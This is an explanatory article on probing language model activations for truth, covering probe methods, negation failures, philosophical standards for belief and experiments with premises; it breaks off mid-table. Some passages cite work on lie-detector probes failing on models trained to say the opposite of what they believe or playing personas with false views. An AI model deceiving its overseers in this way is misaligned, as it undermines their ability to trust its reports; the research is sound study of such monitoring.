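# Context-conditional belief representations in language models: detecting them and training probes for them

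## What does a truth probe measure?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. Language models often produce false text, sometimes because they lack the relevant knowledge and sometimes even though they appear to have it. The output alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have tried to read the model's assessment from its activations. They commonly call the result the model's "belief", meaning a quantity they can extract and test. This usage leaves open whether a model believes anything in the way a person does.

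Most early work used single sentences without preceding text. In practice, a statement nearly always follows other text, such as a question, a document or an instruction to play a role, and this context can change the probe's output. Interpreting the change requires some knowledge of how a probe works and what its training rewards.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer takes its input from them and adds its output back to them. At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream". In probing, an activation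 is usually this vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, it has 8,192 numbers.

Attention, one of the two components of each layer, moves information between tokens' streams, and in the models discussed here it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "The earth is round". The vector at "round" can draw on the whole sentence, while the vector at "The" cannot draw on any of the words after it. The vector at "round" can also draw on any text before the sentence, so a probe placed at the end of a statement has access, in principle, to the whole preceding conversation.

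There is some direct evidence that truth information collects at the full stop that ends a statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking for a verdict on "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The verdict moved when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement with its full stop, or at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The end of the statement is the natural place for a probe, because the statement is complete there and the answer has not yet begun. The largest LLaMA-2 model showed the pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words, so the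 full stop is only a sensible default.

### A probe built from four statements

Two dimensions are enough to show the method. Suppose a model produces these activations at the full stop (all the numbers are invented):

| Statement | Label | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Poland. | false | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
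| Tokyo is not in Poland. | true | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

Each activation is the sum of two vectors. The first is (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and the second is (2, 2) for an affirmative statement and (−2, −2) for a negated one. Whoever trains the probe has only the activations and the labels, and has to infer these vectors from them.

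A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector of weights θ is the truth direction. Methods differ in how they choose it.

Mass-mean probing, which Marks and Tegmark introduced, finds a direction θ by subtracting the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), and each statement's score is proportional to its first coordinate. θ points exactly in the direction in which truth changes the vectors. The probe still classifies poorly because negation also changes the first coordinate, so "Tokyo is in Poland" scores higher than "Tokyo is not in Poland". For new data from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct for this by multiplying θ by the inverse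 of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which statements vary for reasons other than truth.

Logistic regression fits θ and b directly to the classification task, adjusting them step by step to reduce the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. When a straight line can separate the two classes, it converges to the line with the widest margin. In the example, this gives a θ proportional to (1, −1), which scores both true statements at 1 and both false ones at −1. This direction is tilted away from (1, 0) to cancel the effect of negation.

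"The truth direction" can mean the direction in which activations move when truth changes, or the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. These can differ, and the difference shows up in interventions on the model. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured the change in how the model judged them, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish translations, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although both had classified the translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

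Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. The four statements make four true–false pairs. The mass-mean probe ranks three of them correctly (AUROC 0.75), and logistic regression ranks all four correctly (AUROC 1). Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false items above true ones.

AUROC is convenient because it needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", but for the same reason it doesn't measure whether a cut-off is in the right place. For example, a mass-mean probe fitted to the two affirmative statements alone has its cut-off midway between them, at 2. Both negated statements score below 2, so the probe labels both false and gets one of them wrong. Its AUROC on that pair is still 1, because the true statement scores −1 and the false one −3. Shifting every score by the same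 amount can greatly reduce accuracy without changing AUROC, and text placed before a statement could well cause such a shift.

### Finding a direction without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced, dispenses with the labels. Its raw material is contrast pairs: a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, or a question answered first "Yes" and then "No". One of the two must be true. The method first subtracts the average activation of all the x⁺ items from each x⁺, and does the same for the x⁻ items, to remove the plain grammatical difference between them. In the example this leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for the Paris pair, and (−1, 0) and (1, 0) for the Tokyo pair. CCS then looks for the probe that minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

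[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is useless but has zero consistency loss. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises that probe by 0.25 per pair. A probe that outputs 0 for everything is also useless and has zero confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1 per pair. To keep both losses low, a probe has to give one member of each pair a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. In the example, p = σ(3x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate, gives about 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of about 0.002.

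The reversed probe, σ(−3x₁), has the same loss. CCS finds an axis but does not determine which end represents truth. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result, so the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. The output also does not measure the model's degree of belief because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe that returns 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by returning 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

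Without the subtraction step, a probe in the example could reach a loss near zero by using the second coordinate to answer "true" to every affirmative sentence and "false" to every negated one, even though it would have no information about truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that removing the most salient difference within the pairs only makes the next difference the most salient, and that one may not be knowledge either.

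### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

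They also tested one change of context, a prefix of questions with wrong answers. It clearly misled only UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, a footnote reports that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may reflect unfamiliar input more than imitation of falsehoods. This weakens the evidence that CCS tracks the model's knowledge when its output differs from that knowledge.

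Marks and Tegmark used only short, uncontroversial sentences with no context, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements were visibly separated along the main axes of variation in the models' activations. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Text probability does not seem to explain these results. For negated statements about cities, truth was negatively correlated with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the sentence (r = −0.63), and probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets.

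### The objection from negation, and the replies

Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that probes find truth at all. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's earlier supervised probe, a small neural network, on LLaMA 30b. At the model's last layer, the probe classified scientific statements it had not been trained on as true or false with 82.6% accuracy. On the same kind of statements with "not" inserted, accuracy fell to 40.8% at the last layer and was 37.3% at two slightly earlier layers, clearly worse than chance. After they added the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

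CCS did no better in their hands, at 50% to 57%. At the last layer one such probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", despite the subtraction step. (Subtracting averages hides only the average difference, and this probe was nonlinear.)

More generally, anyone who trains a probe with labels must use sentences whose truth is settled, and for those sentences "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify" and many other properties. A probe for any of these would pass the test. CCS avoids labels but has the same problem. For any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, equals 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the consistency loss exactly as well as "true" does.

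The replies mostly address the experiments. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalise better when the training data pair statements with their opposites and when the model is larger. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed failures to generalise to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, over six topics. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the stronger models, the type of probe hardly mattered. To check whether a probe could create a truth direction that the model lacked, they also ran probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the real model. They set a low threshold for success on negation, counting any AUROC above 0.5, but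 the improvement with capability is hard to reconcile with the view that probes as such are at fault.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply differently in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, arguing that a model contains both general and narrow truth directions and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data at once did well on each, so poor transfer does not prove that a general direction is missing. However, steering the model along the general direction slightly worsened its preference for correct answers, so the model may make little use of that direction.

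That last finding is relevant to whether a probed representation counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later proposed four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A direction that separates true statements from false ones well, but plays no part in producing the model's answers, meets the accuracy criterion and fails the use criterion.

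The negation failures, then, seem to result from weak models and narrow training data, both of which have improved. The argument about correlates still applies. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", and recent tests have found similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of eight published probes fail when a model plays a persona with false views. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation probes perform much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe.

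### One statement, with and without a premise

Context adds more candidates for what the probe measures. On its own, the statement "Paris is in France" has the activation (3, 2) and a score of 1, so the logistic regression probe from the example classifies it as true. If the sentence "France handed Paris over to Belgium last year" came before it, the activation at the final full stop might move to (0, 2). The score would then be −2, and the probe would classify the same words as false.

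The model may have accepted the premise and changed its representation of where Paris is. Or it may still represent Paris as French while also working out what would follow if the premise were true, and the probe may have detected the latter. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, expect that a model given a premise Q and a hypothesis H might represent both P(H) and P(H|Q), potentially at different points. The score may instead track the answer that a reader of the passage would expect. It is also possible that any unfamiliar opening sentence, even one unrelated to Paris, would have moved the activation just as far. The training set cannot distinguish these explanations because none of its statements followed other text, and without a premise P(H) and P(H|Q) are equal.

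## What would it mean for a model's belief to depend on its context?

When a premise Q comes before a hypothesis H, a probe's output for H could correspond to at least three probabilities, which Schouten and colleagues call prior, conditional and marginal belief. The prior belief, P(H), ignores the premise. The conditional belief, P(H|Q), assumes the premise is true. The marginal belief takes into account the probability the model assigns to the premise. It is the probability that H and Q are both true plus the probability that H is true and Q is false.

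### Prior, conditional and marginal belief

Suppose a model has read a little about a mountain village. Q is "The village lies above 1,500 metres" and H is "The village has snow every winter". The model gives Q a probability of 0.9. It gives H a probability of 0.8 if Q is true and 0.3 if Q is false. Its prior belief in H is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

The conditional belief is 0.8 if the context affirms Q and 0.3 if it denies Q, because the model treats the context's claim as true. The marginal belief is 0.75 in both cases, because it uses the model's own probability of 0.9 for Q regardless of the context's claim about the altitude.

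The axioms of probability require the prior and marginal beliefs to be equal. H is true either with Q or without it, so the probabilities of those two cases must add up to P(H). Schouten and colleagues still distinguish the two beliefs, because a marginal belief depends on how the model relates Q to H, and a real model may not satisfy the axioms. If the prompt doesn't mention altitude, the model might give H only 0.6 because nothing led it to retrieve what it knows about the altitude. A sentence about the altitude, whether an affirmation or a denial, could prompt the model to use that knowledge and raise the answer to 0.75, even if the model didn't treat the premise as true.

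Affirming the premise moves the conditional belief by only 0.05, because the model already accepted the premise, while denying it moves the belief by 0.45. Premise sensitivity counts only affirmed premises, so a probe that tracked conditional belief perfectly could score low on it and seem to track the prior. Comparing affirmed with denied premises, as Schouten and colleagues' error scores do, better distinguishes probes that track conditional belief from those that track the prior.

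### Conditional belief and belief in a conditional

Probing the model on the sentence "If Q, then H" may not measure P(H|Q), because the probability of the sentence may not equal the conditional probability. Let Q be "the village is on the coast" and H be "the village has a ferry port", and suppose the model gives Q a probability of 0.1 and H a probability of 0.2 given Q. In elementary logic, "if Q, then H" is a material conditional, which is false only when Q is true and H is false. Its probability here is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, although P(H|Q) is only 0.2.

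Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the low probability of Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conditionals* gives an example of how badly this fits ordinary reasoning. Someone who expects the Republicans to lose an election would have to think it likely that they will double income tax if they win.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a different procedure, now known as the Ramsey test, in which a person judges "if Q, then H" by hypothetically adding Q to their beliefs and seeing how strongly they then believe H. The result is their conditional belief, which is 0.2 in the port example. Ramsey added that for someone who is certain that Q is false, the question can only be about what follows from particular laws or hypotheses. This matters for experiments with plainly false premises, because P(H|Q) is normally defined as P(Q and H) divided by P(Q), which is undefined when P(Q) is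 zero.

Perhaps some reading of "if Q, then H" other than the material conditional has a probability that always equals P(H|Q). An ordinary truth probe could then obtain the conditional belief from that one sentence. The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that this cannot work in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives a short version of the proof, which assumes that the equality still holds after one learns something new:

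1. After learning that H is true, one must give "if Q, then H" a probability of 1, because H is certain whether or not Q is true.
2. After learning that H is false, one must give it a probability of 0 for the same reason.
3. Before learning either, its probability is the average of these values, weighted by P(H) and P(not H). That is 1 × P(H) + 0 × P(not H) = P(H).

In the snow example, the conditional would need a probability of both 0.8 and 0.75. The equality holds only when Q makes no difference to H, hence the name "triviality result". Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. Some say that conditionals are neither true nor false, and that accepting one just means having a high conditional belief. It is also uncertain whether people equate the probability of a conditional with the conditional probability in practice. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and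 Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, finds that the experimental evidence for this is weak.

P(H|Q) is still a sound quantity despite this result. If probes gave well-calibrated probabilities of 0.72 for "Q and H" and 0.9 for Q, dividing the first by the second would give P(H|Q) = 0.8. But a probe that correctly reads the probability of "if Q, then H" may not measure how strongly the model believes H given Q.

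At least some language models' assent to a conditional reflects whether its first half is relevant to its second, as well as conditional belief. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) gave four models 144 conditionals set in everyday scenarios. It asked separately how probable the second half was supposing the first, how probable the whole conditional was, and how acceptable it was. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" can have a high conditional probability and still sound wrong, because the socks are irrelevant. With prompts that contained no worked examples, and after allowing for conditional probability, Qwen2.5-72B rated conditionals about 30 points higher out of 100 when the first half supported the second than when the two were unrelated, while for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was about one point.

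### Testimony, supposition, fiction, role and instruction

The purpose of the premise determines which of the three beliefs a reader should have. The table shows five ways a context can bear on the statement "Paris is in France", and how a rational and cooperative reader would respond to each.

| Context | Example | Reader's own belief | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A newspaper reports that France has handed Paris over to Belgium. | Changes as far as the newspaper is reliable | States the revised belief |
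| Supposition | "Suppose France had handed Paris over to Belgium." | Stays the same | States what follows from the premise |
| Fiction | A novel opens with the handover. | Stays the same | States what is true in the story |
| Assigned role | "You are a minister who believes that Paris is now Belgian." | Stays the same | States what the minister would say |
| Instruction | "Answer every question about geography incorrectly." | Stays the same | Gives the false answer |

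The answer to "Is Paris in France?" could be "no" in all five cases, but only testimony gives the reader a reason to change their mind. The other cases call for a different attitude to the same sentence. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in terms of what counts as a mistake. If you believe you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you are not, your belief is defective, but you make no mistake by only imagining it.

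Testimony usually leads to a belief somewhere between the marginal and the conditional one, a possibility that Schouten and colleagues allow for. Suppose that a guidebook is right about altitudes 80% of the time, and that what it prints depends only on the altitude. If it lists the village as above 1,500 metres, the probability of Q rises from 0.9 to about 0.97, and that of snow every winter from 0.75 to about 0.79. If it lists the village as lower, the two probabilities fall to about 0.69 and 0.65. A reader who trusted the guidebook completely would put the probability of snow at 0.8 or 0.3, depending on the listing, and one who ignored it would stay at 0.75.

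Supposition comes in two forms. Someone may accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first keeps the known fact that Kennedy was killed and asks who did it. The second imagines a different course of events. The encyclopedia's entry on the logic of conditionals uses 100 straws to show how far the corresponding probabilities can differ. Ninety straws are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. Someone draws a straw, and the question is how probable it is that the straw is shorter than 15 cm if it is longer than 10 cm. Conditional probability discards the 90 short straws, and one of the remaining ten is shorter than 15 cm, which gives 0.1. Imaging instead treats each short straw as if it had the nearest length that fits the supposition, 11 cm, which gives 0.91. An experimenter whose prompt opens with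 "Suppose" therefore has to make clear which kind of supposition is meant before anyone can call the model's response incoherent.

Real prompts often don't make clear what a sentence is for. On its own, "France handed Paris over to Belgium last year" could come from a news report, a novel or a logic exercise, and a careful reader would consider all three. The categories also overlap. A novel may describe real streets accurately, and a prompt that assigns a role may also give the correct date. So when a probe's output changes after a false premise with no surrounding context, it is hard to classify the change as right or wrong.

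### Four standards for a belief that varies with context

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use mainly for beliefs at a single time, and each needs some interpretation when the context varies.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into believing falsehoods. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models perform well. Misleading contexts raise the same problem, because a model that reasons well will trust a mostly reliable guidebook and become less accurate when the guidebook is wrong. Testing conditional beliefs requires the correct value of P(H|Q), which cannot be determined from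 the truth of H alone.

Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Obeying the probability axioms already restricts the model's conditional beliefs. For example, if it gives Q a probability of 0.9, and H a probability of 0.8 given Q and 0.3 given not-Q, then its prior for H must be 0.75 to be coherent. How its beliefs should change after it reads something is a separate question. The standard Bayesian answer is conditionalisation, which sets the new belief in H equal to the old P(H|Q) when the model learns Q and nothing more. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some such requirement may be reasonable within a single conversation, but leave the matter open. The question doesn't arise when the model only supposes Q, because it never comes to believe Q.

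Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein count a truth direction that reverses between topics as two methods, and a direction that reverses when the model starts to play a role would seem to fail the requirement for the same reason. However, they tie this standard to the techniques available. If researchers could predict from the context how to read the activations, a more complicated method could still be uniform.

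To meet the use criterion, a model must rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper into the rain, it was probably using that belief. This test needs more care when the model is playing a role, because a deceiver also benefits from true beliefs but uses them to say different things. A mismatch between the probe's output and the model's words therefore does not prove that the model isn't using the representation. When the model is supposing something, we would expect it to use the representation to draw conclusions under the supposition and to stop using it afterwards.

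### Whether there is a belief to change

These standards describe what would make a representation belief-like. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and they would interpret a probe whose output changes with context differently depending on their position.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should explain AI systems through attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Researchers need to identify the attitude as well as the active proposition, because a model could represent the same proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. People who doubt that AI systems have minds can still use this approach, because Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that require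 no more of a mind than a thermostat has.

Chalmers also separates lasting beliefs from active judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. In a neural network, the lasting beliefs would be in the weights, which stay fixed during a conversation, and the judgements in the activations. A probe reads only the activations, so a change in its output could at most reveal a changed judgement. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt has no stable belief on the matter. It may be in a state like the one the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", perhaps with beliefs relative to a context.

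For Hofweber and colleagues, the answer depends on training. A belief is a state whose purpose is to be true, and the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text have the purpose of fitting that text. Even an accurate model of the world inside it would not consist of beliefs, because a false one that predicted the text better would serve its purpose better. Training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a new purpose, and they may then become beliefs. (Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge an objection here: human raters reward what they take to be true.)

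Whether a model ought to be coherent depends on the same distinction. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that only has to imitate it has no reason to be consistent, but a model that aims at truth does. Suppose such a model gives both H and "not H" a probability of 0.6. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the squared distances from the truth add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not H is true. Giving each a probability of 0.5 would lower the total to 0.50 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved that beliefs that violate the axioms of probability always have a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case.

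Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the argument to Bayesian updating. They think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, which neither perceives the world nor, in their view, learns from others as people do. This is hard to accept for models that answer questions about documents in their prompts. Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to the idea that a model can learn from a prompt and temporarily revise its beliefs. If they are right, we can criticise a model for ignoring reliable testimony, whereas Hofweber and colleagues' view only lets us ask whether the model's beliefs are consistent after it has read the testimony.

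On the role-play view, the model may not have a belief to revise. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as a language model that continues a text as its current character plausibly would. They consider a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France as the champions. They argue that the model is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person whose information dates from 2018, and that it does not literally believe its answer. The helpful assistant is itself a character, so there would be no special reason to treat a model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as the ordinary assistant, as the model's own.

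Their comparison with the game of twenty questions shows why a model may lack an inner state it appears to have. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object answers each question consistently and finally names a teapot. If the user has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, when a new prompt changes a probe's output for H, the model may have switched to a character with a different view rather than revised a belief.

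Herrmann and Levinstein reject one common argument for this conclusion, that a system that only predicts text cannot really know anything. They find this argument in earlier work by Shanahan. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a means to it. A model could likewise track the truth as a means to predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that tracking the truth merely as a means does not amount to belief, so the dispute is partly about the word "belief" and partly about the facts. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that had not been fine-tuned, and they concede that the line between a model and its characters may start to break down once developers fine-tune it. They also take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. If a probe found a truth signal that stayed the same across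 characters and influenced what each of them said, it would be hard to attribute that signal to any single character. If every such signal changed with the role, a probe could find at most the context-relative beliefs that Chalmers describes.

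## Do probes respond to a premise as they should?

Schouten and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how a probe's output for a hypothesis changes when a premise comes before it. They placed related, unrelated and meaningless premises before the same hypotheses, affirming some and denying others, and compared the results with the outputs expected from a prior, conditional or marginal belief. The figures below come from the July 2025 version of their paper, which differs from the first version. That version covers Llama 2 7B and 13B, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning.

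### The prompts

The first dataset, EntailmentBank, pairs answers to school science questions with the facts that support them. A prompt gives a question with two possible answers, then one or more premises, then the hypothesis. For example, one question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. They entail the hypothesis if it gives December as the answer and contradict it if it gives June.

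Each premise and each hypothesis states that a quoted sentence is "correct" or "incorrect". Changing that one word turns an affirmed premise into a denied one. Inserting "not" into the quoted sentence would preserve part of its content. For example, "four children are not playing in some water" still implies that there are four children, whereas calling "four children are playing in some water" incorrect leaves open that there are three. The probe's input is the activation at the full stop after "correct" or "incorrect".

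The second dataset, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences about photographs. The prompt mentions a picture A and an unrelated picture B. For example, the premise might describe A as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. The model is shown no picture, so it has no prior knowledge to rely on. Some of SNLI's labels can be predicted from the wording of the hypothesis, and a probe trained on hypotheses alone could learn just that pattern. Such a probe should not respond sensibly to a premise.

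Schouten and colleagues tested every hypothesis alone and after an affirmed, denied, unrelated or scrambled premise. In EntailmentBank, the unrelated premises are facts that the annotators considered for the explanation but left out. In SNLI, they are descriptions from other items, applied to picture B. Scrambling replaces every letter at random, so that "Fog is made of water droplets" becomes "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk". Even a hypothesis tested "alone" follows the question or the sentence about the two pictures.

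### Training with and without premises

The researchers trained one group of probes on hypotheses alone and another on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. They then froze each probe and applied it unchanged to all five conditions. In EntailmentBank, the right answer is also the one that the affirmed premises entail, so a probe trained with premises could learn to detect truth, entailment or a mixture of the two.

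Three of the probing methods were mass-mean probing, logistic regression and CCS. On these data, CCS often failed to settle on a good solution, so Schouten and colleagues introduced a variant, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR). It treats the truth direction θ, a vector of length 1, as pointing straight out of a mirror. The mirror image of an activation x⁻ is

Px⁻ = x⁻ − 2(θ·x⁻)θ

and CCR looks for the θ that minimises the squared distance between x⁺ and Px⁻, averaged over the contrast pairs. After the subtraction step, the Paris pair from the first section had the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With θ = (1, 0), the mirror image of (−1, 0) is (1, 0), and the loss is zero. With θ = (0, 1), the mirror leaves (−1, 0) where it is, and the loss is 4. The second θ would give both statements a probability of 0.5, a useless solution that CCS needs its confidence loss to exclude. With 30 random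 starting points, CCR had reached the same accuracy every time after 1,000 training steps, while CCS had not. Reversing θ produces the same mirror, so CCR doesn't determine which end represents truth either.

For each hypothesis, the final output averages the probe's probability for the "correct" version with 1 minus its probability for the "incorrect" version. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. If a premise raises both by 0.1, the output is still 0.75, so a uniform shift largely cancels out.

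### Four error scores

A probe's output is p₀ for the hypothesis alone, p₊ after an affirmed premise, and p₋ after a denied premise. The premise effect, PE, is p₊ − p₀. Premise sensitivity is the average absolute value of PE, which would be near zero for a probe that tracked prior belief. Four error scores express other changes in output as multiples of PE, so that probes with strong and weak responses can be compared.

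| Score | Definition | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | \|output after scrambled premise − p₀\| / \|PE\| | a meaningless premise changes nothing |
| E2 | \|output after unrelated premise − p₀\| / \|PE\| | an unrelated premise changes nothing |
| E3 | (p₋ − p₀) / PE, or 0 if that is negative | denial never moves the output the same way as affirmation |
| E4 | \|p₋ − p₊\| / \|PE\| | affirmation and denial give the same output |

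E1 and E2 should be low for all three kinds of belief. E3 tests for conditional belief. A coherent prior for H is a weighted average of P(H|Q) and P(H|not Q), so if affirming Q raises the probability of H, denying Q must lower it. E4 tests for marginal belief, which does not depend on whether the context affirms or denies Q.

The logistic regression probe at layer 14 of Llama 2 7B, trained on EntailmentBank without premises, is a convenient example. Its average output was 0.50 for hypotheses alone, 0.75 for entailed hypotheses after affirmed premises and 0.61 after denied ones. The premise effect is 0.25, which gives

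E3 = (0.61 − 0.50)/0.25 = 0.44
E4 = |0.61 − 0.75|/0.25 = 0.56

Denying the premises moved the output in the same direction as affirming them, but less than half as far. Whenever p₋ lies between p₀ and p₊, E3 and E4 add up to 1. A perfect conditional belief would score 0 on E3 and at least 1 on E4, while a marginal belief with any premise effect would score 1 on E3 and 0 on E4. These averages are about halfway between these two cases.

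The published scores for the same probe are quite different, at 0.28 for E3 and 1.15 for E4, which is much closer to conditional belief. Schouten and colleagues calculate the scores for each item and then take a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values. An average of ratios can differ greatly from a ratio of averages, as two invented items show:

| | Alone | Affirmed | Denied | E3 | E4 |
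|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Item B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Scores from the average outputs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Average of the items' scores | | | | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The 0.50 also covers both entailed and contradicted hypotheses. A probe that can tell right answers from wrong ones without premises must give the entailed hypotheses an average above 0.50. If that average were 0.65, the same outputs after premises would give an E3 of 0 and an E4 of 1.4.

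Dividing by the premise effect can produce a high score even when the beliefs are coherent. In the mountain village example, affirming the premise raised the conditional belief by 0.05 and denying it lowered the belief by 0.45, which is coherent but gives an E4 of 10. An unrelated sentence that moved the output by only 0.05 would have an E2 of 1. A high E1 or E2 can therefore mean that irrelevant text had a large effect, or that the relevant premise had a small one because the model already accepted it. The second explanation is a real possibility with school science.

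E3 has a further weakness when there are several premises, because the denied version of an EntailmentBank prompt denies each of them. Denial is guaranteed to lower the probability of the conclusion only when there is a single premise. Suppose two switches control a lamp, which is on when they are in the same position. "The upstairs switch is up" and "the downstairs switch is up" together entail that the lamp is on, but the lamp is also on if both sentences are false. A reader with perfect conditional beliefs would give the same answer in both cases and score like someone with marginal beliefs. Such cases are probably rare in school science.

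### Accurate probes that irrelevant text can move

The table shows the logistic regression probes at the layer where each was most accurate. Accuracy refers to hypotheses after affirmed premises.

| Model and dataset | Trained with premises? | Accuracy | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, EntailmentBank | no | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Llama 2 7B, EntailmentBank | yes | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
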